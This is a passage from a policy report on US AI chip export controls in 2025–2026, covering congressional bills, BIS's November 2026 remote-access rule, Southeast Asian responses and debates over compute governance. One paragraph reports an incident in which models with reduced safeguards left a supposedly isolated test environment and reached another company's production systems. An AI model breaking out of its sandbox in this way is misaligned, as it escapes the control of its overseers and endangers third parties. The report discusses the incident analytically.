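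Townhall's writer blames Biden-era controls for creating openings that Huawei exploited. This is plausible for 2022 to 2025, when Washington barred Nvidia's best chips. It explains less about the H200 in 2026, when BIS had licensed hundreds of thousands of the chips and Beijing was refusing them. Mast and Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House intelligence committee, made the opposite claim, that the controls on chips and chip-making tools had "strengthened America’s advantage" (House Intelligence Committee (2026)). They said so after a classified briefing, so outsiders cannot weigh the evidence.

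### Bills in Congress

Members of both parties tried to limit the sales by law. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, would have given American customers priority over Chinese customers in buying advanced chips. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia and the White House opposed it, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). BIS adopted much the same idea through the supply certificates in its January 2026 rule, but it can change that rule at any time, which it could not do with a law.

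Mast's AI Overwatch Act would require Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip licences for China and other countries of concern, and Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution. Mast modelled this procedure on Congress's existing review of major arms sales. According to Esposito and Sergi, Commerce would also have to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than the H200, and for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that came close to the bill's limits. The second provision is aimed at chips like the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just under a threshold.

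Mast at first defended the H200 decision. He answered "Dominate" when asked in December 2025 to explain the White House's reasoning, according to Fox News' *Trump's green light for Nvidia sales to China sparks alarm*. By January he was publicly telling Sacks that he would give Trump the opposite advice. His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Conservative activists objected that the bill took power away from the president.

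The bill would limit Trump's authority less than its critics claimed. He could veto a joint resolution blocking a licence, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override him. The bill would also ban sales of Blackwell chips, a policy Trump says he supports, while H200 sales would remain possible. The committee set the ban at two years, and later drafts cut it to at least 18 months. The 30-day notice might matter more than the ban or the power to block licences, because Congress would learn about approvals such as Tencent's before the chips left, instead of six months later.

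The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism that tracks their location or monitors inventories. The Semiconductor Industry Association called these mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belonged to an industry group that had made the same objection, but around the beginning of December 2026 it announced that some cloud customers outside the United States would have to install its own tracking software, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible. Tracking would help catch smugglers, but it could also reduce legal sales to China, where concern about Nvidia's ability to track its hardware has already caused friction. Supporters of the sales could reasonably say that Beijing will not let its companies depend on chips that the US government can track.

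Townhall's writer opposed these bills and the Match Act, which concerns chip-making equipment, by comparing them with a 1998 law he had voted for. That law put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them that way. The comparison is a fair warning about measures that would affect every foreign buyer, such as chip tracking. It is a weaker argument against a ban on Blackwell sales to China, because Beijing was already paying for a supply chain without American parts and had rejected the chips it could buy.

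The administration helped draft the bills but did not endorse them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Bessent said on 20 November that he saw no need for more limits on older chips, according to Báo Quảng Ninh (2026), a Vietnamese newspaper. Congress went ahead anyway, but the House had passed its defence bill without comparable provisions, as Kasanmascheff notes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), so supporters needed negotiators to add them to the final version.

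On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach all three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported this the next day in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, when leaders had not yet released the text and neither house had voted on it.

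## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them abroad. The 2023 controls required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed (D:5) country. BIS's example was a Chinese cloud company with a data centre in another country. A Malaysian company that bought chips for its own data centre and rented them to a Chinese customer was not obviously covered. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) names Southeast Asia as one place where Chinese companies rented capacity in this way. BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 restricts the practice and also removes the AI Diffusion Rule.

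### Renting abroad before the rule

In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He estimated that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over the previous few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Some of it belonged to American companies, but he thought that ByteDance and other Chinese companies accounted for a lot. He was speaking in conversation and gave no breakdown. Trade figures are also consistent with a boom, with Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips (National Law Review, 2026).

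For Washington, renting out chips is safer than selling them in that the chips stay outside China and the operator can cut off a customer, whereas nobody can take back an H200 delivered to Hangzhou. But a customer who rents 50,000 H100s for two months can train a model and copy its weights home, so cutting off access afterwards achieves little.

BIS had long held that renting out computing power was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's warning about cloud training, and its May 2025 policy statement covered only training for weapons or military intelligence, so ordinary commercial rentals continued.

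BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, dealt with a different gap, which BIS had created by accident. In January 2025, BIS had moved the 2023 headquarters test for the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. Four months later, it stopped enforcing that requirement. Exporters then asked whether they could sell H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Singapore.

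BIS answered that they still needed a licence, because the headquarters test predated the AI Diffusion Rule. Wise (2026), in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*, thought this closed the ambiguity. The guidance did so for companies that bought chips, but it did not mention renting. BIS added that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the regulations did not have to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice". That could reassure an operator with Chinese tenants, but the statement did not specify whether serving them counted as complying.

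### The 12 million TPP threshold

The new control applies to advanced chips, and computers containing them, bound for a data centre in any foreign country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from Macau or the D:5 countries access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions. National Law Review calculated how much hardware would cross the threshold.

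| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack with 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Under the training assumptions used earlier, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The threshold therefore stops Chinese companies from training frontier models on rented chips abroad without a licence, but lets them do research, train small models or run a modest service.

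WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, since an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule let a buyer import more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence. The comparison is a little misleading, because that exception was never open to Chinese companies. Its limit also applied to a year's purchases, while the new threshold applies to the computing power a data centre makes available to restricted customers.

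BIS adds together the access provided by "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work between them as one system. Suppose an operator in Sarovia, the invented middle-tier country, has three sites and rents 300 H100s at each to Chinese customers. Each site provides 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold. If the sites work as one system, the total is 14.2 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence for further chips.

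A Chinese company could still try to rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because chips training the same model have to exchange data constantly. Running copies of a finished model across separate sites would be easier. BIS wants to restrict both activities, but the threshold is better suited to restricting training. If the customer used its own software to join the ten sites, they might also count as linked data centres, because the definition includes digital connections. Each operator would then need to know about the others.

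The review standard is surprisingly mild. BIS presumes it will refuse licences to sell Blackwell chips to China, but it will consider case by case whether a data centre in Malaysia may rent the same chips to Alibaba. The operator can end a rental, which may justify some difference in treatment. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what it will weigh in these decisions, so applicants cannot tell how large the difference is.

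The control does not cover data centres inside the United States. National Law Review points out that a chip in Virginia has not left the country, so there is no export to license. ByteDance could therefore rent 50,000 H100s there without needing permission under this rule, though the older restrictions on weapons and military-intelligence work would still apply. American investigators can inspect a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, but the customer can do the same things with the trained model in either case.

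BIS exempts access that restricted companies use only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that recommends products to shoppers or videos to users of a social network. The supplier must report the arrangement, and the system may not generate new content. BIS says it exempts these systems because they do not pose the same threat to national security. Yet it names "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers behind the rule, and a social network's recommender determines which posts people see. The limit on use will also be hard to enforce, because a company can use the same rented chips to train a language model without the supplier noticing.

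### What a seller has to know

The control depends on what the seller knows, which would normally give sellers a reason to ask few questions. To discourage this, BIS expects them to obtain evidence of each data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

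The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership by anyone in Macau or a D:5 country, so that a Chinese company cannot avoid the control by spinning off a subsidiary. They are broader than the licence requirement, which depends on where a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is. A Sarovian start-up with one small Chinese investor would not normally count as a restricted company, but it would appear in the data centre's records. A cautious seller might prefer a data centre without such customers.

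Indirect access also counts. Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a Sarovian data centre, which rents 2,000 of them to a German software company that uses them to train a model for a Chinese carmaker. WilmerHale interprets the requirement as one that can apply here too, so Nvidia would need to learn about the carmaker, three steps away from the sale.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts renting to restricted companies above the threshold, whoever owns or operates it needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Suppliers must warn recipients of this requirement. Operators also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content, according to Morrison Foerster.

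### Existing customers and BIS's legal authority

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS says that those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", but Legal 500 could not find an answer on what happens to a data centre that has applied but is still waiting for a decision at the deadline.

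BIS also now says that the 2023 words "for an entity" already covered chips exported to a data centre if a restricted company was its main remote user, with more than half of the centre's computing power. It says companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". The older test and the new threshold cover different cases, as these examples with a single Chinese customer show.

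| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese company | TPP rented | Share of the total | Control that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 79.2 million | 5% | The new threshold |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 23.7 million | 75% | Both |
| 400 | 300 | 4.7 million | 75% | The 2023 control, as BIS now interprets it |
| 2,000 | 500 | 7.9 million | 25% | Neither |

National Law Review mocks the claim as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier data centres "contestable". Both have good grounds, because BIS did not state the 50% test in its May 2026 guidance on the same 2023 requirement, and it had told cloud companies for years that renting was outside its rules. HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* says that serving Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent was not illegal before the November rule. BIS's reading is not absurd,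 since a company that fills a data centre for one customer could be said to have bought the chips for that customer, but operators could hardly have guessed that the threshold was 50%.

A more basic doubt is whether BIS may regulate renting at all. The Export Control Reform Act lets it control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and a rental moves none of these. BIS therefore regulates the chips. This works best for new sales, because the seller is exporting chips and BIS has long restricted exports according to their intended use. For chips already abroad, BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer, even though the chip does not move.

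That argument does not help BIS with an operator that has served Chinese customers since it opened, because the operator's use of the chips has not changed. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence would lift in such a case. This may be why BIS threatens these operators with restrictions on future exports instead of fines.

BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act adds to the doubt about its authority. The bill would extend BIS's powers to chips that foreign adversaries use through the cloud. It won some support from both parties but has not become law. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have, so BIS's support is not an admission that it lacked the power. But a company challenging the rule in court would certainly cite that support.

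### Licences for five countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement applies to all customers and quantities, with a few licence exceptions. For example, a Brazilian university that wants eight H100s generally has to apply for a licence.

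BIS will consider each application's effect on US national security and foreign policy, and how well the country controls exports and cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, a lower status in US export controls, and bans on companies involved. It does not define "tolerating evasion".

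Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need these licences, provided that the supplier reports each month on who received which chips, how many, and their TPP. Microsoft can therefore expand its data centres in Malaysia without applying, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for BIS's approval. American ownership may make it easier to investigate a diversion, and the monthly reports give BIS a record to check. But the exclusion favours American cloud companies regardless of how good their security is. WilmerHale notes that American companies, like any others, still need a licence to serve restricted companies above 12 million TPP from data centres abroad.

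BIS also tightened the controls on chip designers. Factories that make the most advanced logic chips must presume that they are making controlled data-centre chips. BIS removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers from China, the five countries and certain others. It aimed to stop Chinese companies from designing their own chips and having them made elsewhere, but the change may also affect friendly countries. Holland & Knight single out Israel, whose designers cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

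### How the rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule

In August 2026 CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces the regulations, still showed one of the AI Diffusion Rule's caps, which barred companies with a universal authorisation from placing more than 25% of their advanced computing power outside the United States and its partner countries. According to a second article in National Law Review (2026), BIS has now deleted the country tiers, the control on model weights (ECCN 4E091), the licence exceptions for partner countries and small orders, and the authorisations for data centres. BIS has also removed the worldwide licence requirement, so exporters no longer have to worry that a later administration will apply it to new shipments.

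BIS kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule that the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced for advanced chips. The new control depends on it, because without US jurisdiction over chips made in Taiwan, BIS could not require a licence when a Malaysian data centre buys them.

Legal 500 published its analysis under the title "AI Diffusion" 2.0. The two rules have some features in common, but they restrict different things.

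| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries where chips need a licence | All, with exceptions for the United States' partners and small orders | About 45 |
| Data centres elsewhere | Limits and security conditions for approved companies | A licence if they serve restricted companies above the threshold |
| What BIS counts | TPP that buyers, countries and cloud companies acquire | TPP that restricted companies can use |
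| National caps | 790 million TPP per middle-tier country, with ways to obtain more | None |
| Closed model weights | A licence above a training threshold | No control under this rule |
| Renting chips to Chinese companies | A warning about training covered models, and conditions on approved data centres | A licence above 12 million TPP, for training or running models |

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Polish company's order for 20,000 H100s would have needed a licence and counted against Poland's allocation. Under the November 2026 rule, the company can buy them without a licence if it has no restricted customers, although the seller will ask whether it does. The Bureau of Industry and Security now decides mainly by who will use the chips, so it has little reason to limit how many go to Poland.

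The label suits Malaysia better. A local data-centre company there again needs US permission to grow, and American competitors again have an easier route. In some ways its position is worse than in January 2025, when it had an allowance for small orders and a presumption of approval up to a published cap. Now BIS decides case by case, starting with the first chip. On the other hand, there is no longer a cap on how many chips BIS can license for Malaysia.

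BIS calls the data-centre control "a logical extension of existing controls", meaning those that stop Chinese companies from buying chips. That is the better description, because the AI Diffusion Rule distributed computing power among nearly all countries, while the new rule is meant to keep it from a particular group of companies. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) makes a similar contrast between the old worldwide tiers and the new focus on remote access and risky destinations.

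In January 2025 BIS expected foreign companies to rent chips, and planned to stop some of them from taking home the weights of the resulting models. It now restricts the rental and has no general control on the weights. A Chinese company that trains a model in Virginia, or abroad under a licence, faces no requirement under ECCN 4E091 when it downloads the weights. BIS could write such a condition into individual licences, as it did for buyers of H200s in China, but it does not tell applicants in the published rule to expect one.

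### Megaspeed and the dispute inside the administration

Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, is the best-known example of the business the rule addresses. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). At the price used earlier in this report, $23,500 a chip, that would buy about 200,000 H100s. Investigators in Singapore and the United States examined whether the company had helped Chinese customers get round the controls. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China and says its business is lawful.

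The case became a scandal in November 2026, when the press reported a relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed who is not related to him. US intelligence reportedly suspected her of working for China's Ministry of State Security. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned on 23 November. The spying allegation remains unproven. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, that officials disagreed about the strength of the evidence, and that Beijing denied the allegation. President Trump said Jensen Huang had told him he knew nothing of the suspicions.

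Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The rule came out four days after Huang resigned, but officials had probably been working on it for longer. It fills 132 pages, and The Information had already described much of its content, including a longer list of countries that has Norway and South Africa on it. On the day Huang resigned, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to secure capacity abroad before a rule arrived. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing more than its content.

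It also exposed a quarrel between departments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of frustrating attempts to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. He said the Treasury, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had favoured the listing for months (HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal*). In its press release announcing the rule, BIS described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

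WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of how divided the government was over whether to issue the rule. That division could affect how the rule works, because BIS still has to decide the licence applications and there are few published criteria. BIS could approve a great deal if it had doubts about the policy, or almost nothing if it were under pressure from the Treasury.

### Responses in Asia and from companies

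On 16 November, Singapore's government defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" (quoted in Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The next day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help US authorities check how companies in Singapore used their chips. He said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but acts against businesses that use it to evade them. The two governments then agreed to work out arrangements for continued access, after the digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS.

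Wong also disputed that Singapore was absorbing huge numbers of chips. In 2025 the country accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1% of the chips were used there, because companies book sales in Singapore and ship the chips directly to other countries (HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*). This weakens trade figures as evidence of a Singaporean data-centre boom. The explanation is less reassuring about diversion, since Singapore tracks the chips used in its own data centres and most of those sold through it never enter the country.

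Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the rule, though he was unsure how it would affect individual companies' financing. He had already said that operators would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

Companies' main worry was delay. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, told CNA in *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that he expected new projects to be delayed by months, and that lenders would not commit money until they knew when chips would arrive. Some Malaysian deals had stopped before the rule came out. He thought operators with Chinese customers would suffer most, followed by local telephone companies, research institutes and governments that wanted to own their chips. He expected customers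 who rent from an American cloud company to notice less.

Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. If Chinese companies lose rented capacity in Malaysia, some of the demand could move to Huawei, but only if Huawei has chips to spare. BIS released the rule as President Trump was leaving for a meeting with Xi Jinping, and Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading company eToro, thought it could give Trump a "fresh bargaining chip". The H20 restriction of 2025 had ended up as a bargaining chip, so a Malaysian operator with Chinese customers had some reason to wait before turning them away. The operator could comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, four weeks before its deadline for a licence.

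## How far official aims explain the changes

In less than two years, US officials set a cap on Poland's chip imports but dropped it before it took effect, licensed H200 sales to Tencent, and then restricted Tencent's rental of better chips in Malaysia. If changing official aims explain these decisions, the controls should have changed when the stated danger changed and stayed much the same when it did not.

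| Measure | Stated danger | Who is restricted | What is counted | What is asked in return | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, surveillance, hostile armed forces | Buyers outside the US and 18 partners, except for small orders | TPP by buyer, country and company | Guarded sites, customer checks, government assurances | Licence for the most advanced closed models |
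| Non-enforcement and guidance, May 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence in arms-embargoed countries | Customers from those countries; users of Huawei's AI chips | Nothing new | More customer checks | Control unenforced |
| Gulf agreements and UAE upgrade, 2025–2026 | Dependence on adversaries' AI; diversion of chips | Gulf buyers without US approval | Chips per agreement; no limit for approved UAE buyers | Investment in the US; security terms, mostly unpublished | No published condition |
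| Rule on sales to China, January 2026 | Military, intelligence and weapons uses; shortages for American buyers | Buyers in China and Macau | Performance per chip; China's total against the American total | Laboratory tests and customer checks; separately, a 25% tariff | Limits on passing on weights trained on rented chips |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Diversion to foreign military intelligence | Every foreign person | Nothing | Safeguards that satisfied the Commerce Secretary | Licence for two named models, including use through an API |
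| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Companies from hostile countries training advanced models on American chips | Those companies; most non-American buyers in five countries | TPP that restricted companies can use | Checks on data centres' customers and their owners | Control removed |

The dangers officials cited did change with the administration. In January 2025 they included amateurs who might make a biological weapon, but from May they were mostly hostile states. A legal summary on Mondaq attributes one of the May guidance documents to BIS's finding that China was diverting advanced chips to military intelligence and weapons programmes. Over the next eighteen months, officials kept citing China and military uses while they loosened some controls and tightened others. In June 2026 they imposed a control and lifted it within three weeks.

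### What lasted and what went

BIS kept the list entries for advanced chips and the TPP measure throughout. It also kept its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips, its bans on weapons and military-intelligence uses, and its presumption against licensing the best chips for China. Most of these provisions date from 2022 and 2023. The main part of the AI Diffusion Rule that BIS kept was the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule.

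Whether the headquarters test lasted is less clear. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Trump's officials disagreed about whether Chinese subsidiaries abroad had ever been free to buy without a licence. The article describes a possible 18-month gap, but BIS had stopped enforcing the worldwide licence requirement only about a year before its May 2026 guidance.

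BIS also kept the power to tell a single company that it needs a licence, a power Commerce used against Anthropic. BIS wrote the same power into the new control on data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and can now notify a supplier that a particular shipment carries an unacceptable risk of serving restricted customers.

The administration dropped the country tiers, national caps, company shares, control on model weights and published security standards. Its new aim explains well why the tiers and caps were removed, because an administration that wanted Poland and India to build on American technology had little reason to ration it. The aim explains less well why the security standards were removed. Microsoft had proposed keeping them without the caps, and requiring buyers to guard their chips is compatible with selling them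 more.

Morrison Foerster sees more continuity than this. In its reading, BIS has expanded its controls since October 2022 "in fits and starts", always to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, similarly wrote in May 2025 that the administration was taking narrower aim at China's access. This explains why the surviving parts are nearly all directed at China, and it suggests that official aims changed mainly for other countries. But BIS also approved 879,868 chips for Chinese buyers in the first months of 2026, a reversal so large that the trend doesn't predict much about the next rule.

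### How well the controls fit a fear of misuse

Most of the conditions in the table fit a concern about misuse. BIS repeatedly asked sellers to check their customers, and in November 2026 it began to count computing power by who uses it. It had already moved in this direction in January, when it required Chinese buyers of H200s to screen out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

The controls match the official aims least well for small groups. A terrorist organisation that needs only a modest model could rent a few hundred chips, and the November threshold would not stop it. Controls on model weights would restrict such a group more directly, but BIS exempted published weights in 2025 and removed the weights control in 2026.

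Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to think about whom a restriction slows down. In his model, actor $i$ finds an adequate substitute for a withheld AI model at a constant rate $\lambda_i$ per year. If releasing the model would give that actor a capability worth $q_i$, the expected gain from release, measured after $t$ years, is

$$\Delta C_i = q_i e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

A high rate means that the actor would probably have found a substitute by then, so withholding the model achieves little against that actor. Commey uses rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, such as the maintainers of open-source software. After a year, release would have added about 39% of the model's value for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers with almost no substitutes would gain nearly all of it. Commey chose these rates as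 illustrations and did not estimate them from cases. He also warns that a restriction can be right even when it delays defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, because opportunists may do a lot of damage and nobody can recall published weights.

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic seems poorly targeted by this standard. Lutnick's stated concern was foreign military intelligence, which has more ways to find a substitute than almost anyone, yet he also cut off foreign defenders. A partial substitute soon appeared. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated intrusion into a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Withholding the closed models could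 therefore still have delayed a capable adversary, though perhaps not for long.

Better algorithms also weaken the November threshold. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. If that means a fivefold gain each year and the pace holds, the 758 H100s that reach the threshold today will be able to do in two years what about 19,000 can do now. On the training assumptions used earlier, 19,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in about five months. So by late 2028, unless BIS lowers the threshold, a Chinese company could stay roughly at the limit and still train the kind of model that the weights control was written for.

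### Limits that no rival accepted

The AI Diffusion Rule's national totals and company shares come closest to what someone worried about structural risks would measure. A less obvious example is the January 2026 rule, in which BIS tied China's supply of each chip model to half the American supply. BIS presented that ratio as protection for American customers, but it also linked the two countries' purchases.

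All of these limits were one-sided, because the United States never limited its own total computing power. *Sovereign by necessity* cites an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. A limit that both governments accepted would therefore cover most of the computing power that matters in a race. Caps on countries such as Brazil and Poland applied mainly to the remaining tenth.

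One-sided control also gives other states a reason to build their own supply. *Sovereign by necessity*, by Woodward and Rogoyski, compares American AI with the Global Positioning System (GPS). Washington kept the ability to deny the satellite signal in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. After the letter to Anthropic, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Beijing's refusal of H200s is a similar response from a rival. Someone who fears races would have predicted both reactions, but neither proves that the controls made a race worse, because China was building its own chip industry before 2025 and Europe had its own reasons to want more control over AI.

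### Whether any developer had to show that its model was safe

BIS asked for windowless server rooms in 2025 and laboratory tests of the chips in 2026, but none of the published rules required developers to submit evidence that a training run or a finished model would behave as intended.

The letter to Anthropic is a partial exception. Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to some users after finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, which implies that officials had looked at the model and its controls. He was concerned that people might get around the safeguards, so this was a test for misuse. The test applied to one company, and Commerce published no standard that another could follow.

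Other governments have used computing power to trigger broader duties. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a domestic threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same figure that BIS used for model weights. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, five days after BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule.

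Defenders of the AI Diffusion Rule can reasonably reply that an export rule did not need to cover everything if another policy dealt with developers at home. But the two policies had no legal connection, so Trump could remove the domestic one while leaving the export rule in place. In June 2026 he created a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release, again separate from the chip controls.

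Export controls do not cover how AI companies test their models, as an incident at OpenAI that summer illustrates. In July the company disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it thought was an isolated test environment, had reached the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment, and object to saying that the models went rogue. Whichever description is right, the remedy was for OpenAI to run its tests differently, and capping chip exports to Poland or checking who rents chips in Malaysia would not have helped.

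Ball argues that only the developer can take primary responsibility for work such as researching how to control models or giving the government models to test before release. He would therefore regulate the company instead of setting thresholds for individual models. Under his proposal, developers could choose to be overseen by private bodies that the government authorises, and in return would get protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

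### Support for the tool and support for a design

The argument for compute governance as common ground is that people who fear misuse, accidents or AI races each have some reason to want control over chips, so they could support it together without first agreeing on which danger is worst. Such control would still be worth having if one of the fears turned out to be exaggerated.

This argument can slide from one claim to a stronger one. Let $S(f,d)$ mean that someone who holds framing $f$ would support design $d$. Then

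$$\forall f\,\exists d\; S(f,d)\quad\text{does not imply}\quad \exists d\,\forall f\; S(f,d)$$

Governments have to adopt a particular design. The practical value of the argument therefore depends on whether one design would satisfy the holders of every framing, rather than on whether each group has some design it would support.

Sastry and colleagues mostly argue for the left side. The mechanisms they discuss include requiring several parties to approve a risky training run, which responds to a fear of accidents, and redistributing AI development among countries, which is closer to a structural remedy. They also say that "subtle details" of design could decide whether a policy does more good than harm. Their paper was published eleven months before the AI Diffusion Rule, so any judgment about whether the record supports their argument is an inference.

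There is evidence that the same controls can serve different aims. Anthropic, which wanted an American lead, and MIRI, which hoped for a coordinated pause, both asked BIS to improve the AI Diffusion Rule instead of abandoning it. The chip definitions, the TPP measure and jurisdiction over foreign factories also outlived the rule, even under an administration that had promised to sell American chips around the world.

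BIS now also expects exporters to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers. People who fear accidents might eventually use this system. A later government could ask the same data centres to report large training runs, or make a safety assessment a condition of supply. Adding such a requirement to an existing system would be easier than building one during an emergency.

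The parts that survived address some fears much better than others. Six measures over nearly two years introduced many checks on customers, but no limit on the United States itself and no published requirement to test models for unintended behaviour. MIRI could support the AI Diffusion Rule as a first step, but the later measures took a different direction. People who agree on a control cannot be sure that officials will use it for the purpose they had in mind. Officials also used this one to seek investment, reward a military ally and raise revenue.

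Caputo observes that most rules for frontier AI, including chip export controls, assume that developers improve models mainly by using more computing power in pretraining, the long first stage of training. If other methods become more important, such as letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers, the rules could miss new sources of risk. Supporters with different fears may all be relying on this assumption, so a single discovery could weaken all of their reasons, even though those reasons look independent.

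Caputo wrote in early 2025, when reports suggested that pretraining was producing smaller gains, and he acknowledged that experts disagreed. His criticism applies more strongly to the weights threshold than to chip controls. Models that reason for longer also need chips, and the November 2026 rule counts the computing power available to a customer whether the customer trains models or runs them. In January 2026, BIS had also added a limit on memory bandwidth, which matters most for running models. Chip controls can adapt to some technical changes if officials keep revising them.

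The record therefore supports the claim that people with different fears can reasonably want the government to keep some control over chips, and that control has lasted. It weighs against the stronger claim that the same design will protect against misuse, accidents and races. The measures did the least for people who fear accidents, though their support would have been just as useful in getting the measures adopted.

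### January and November 2026 compared

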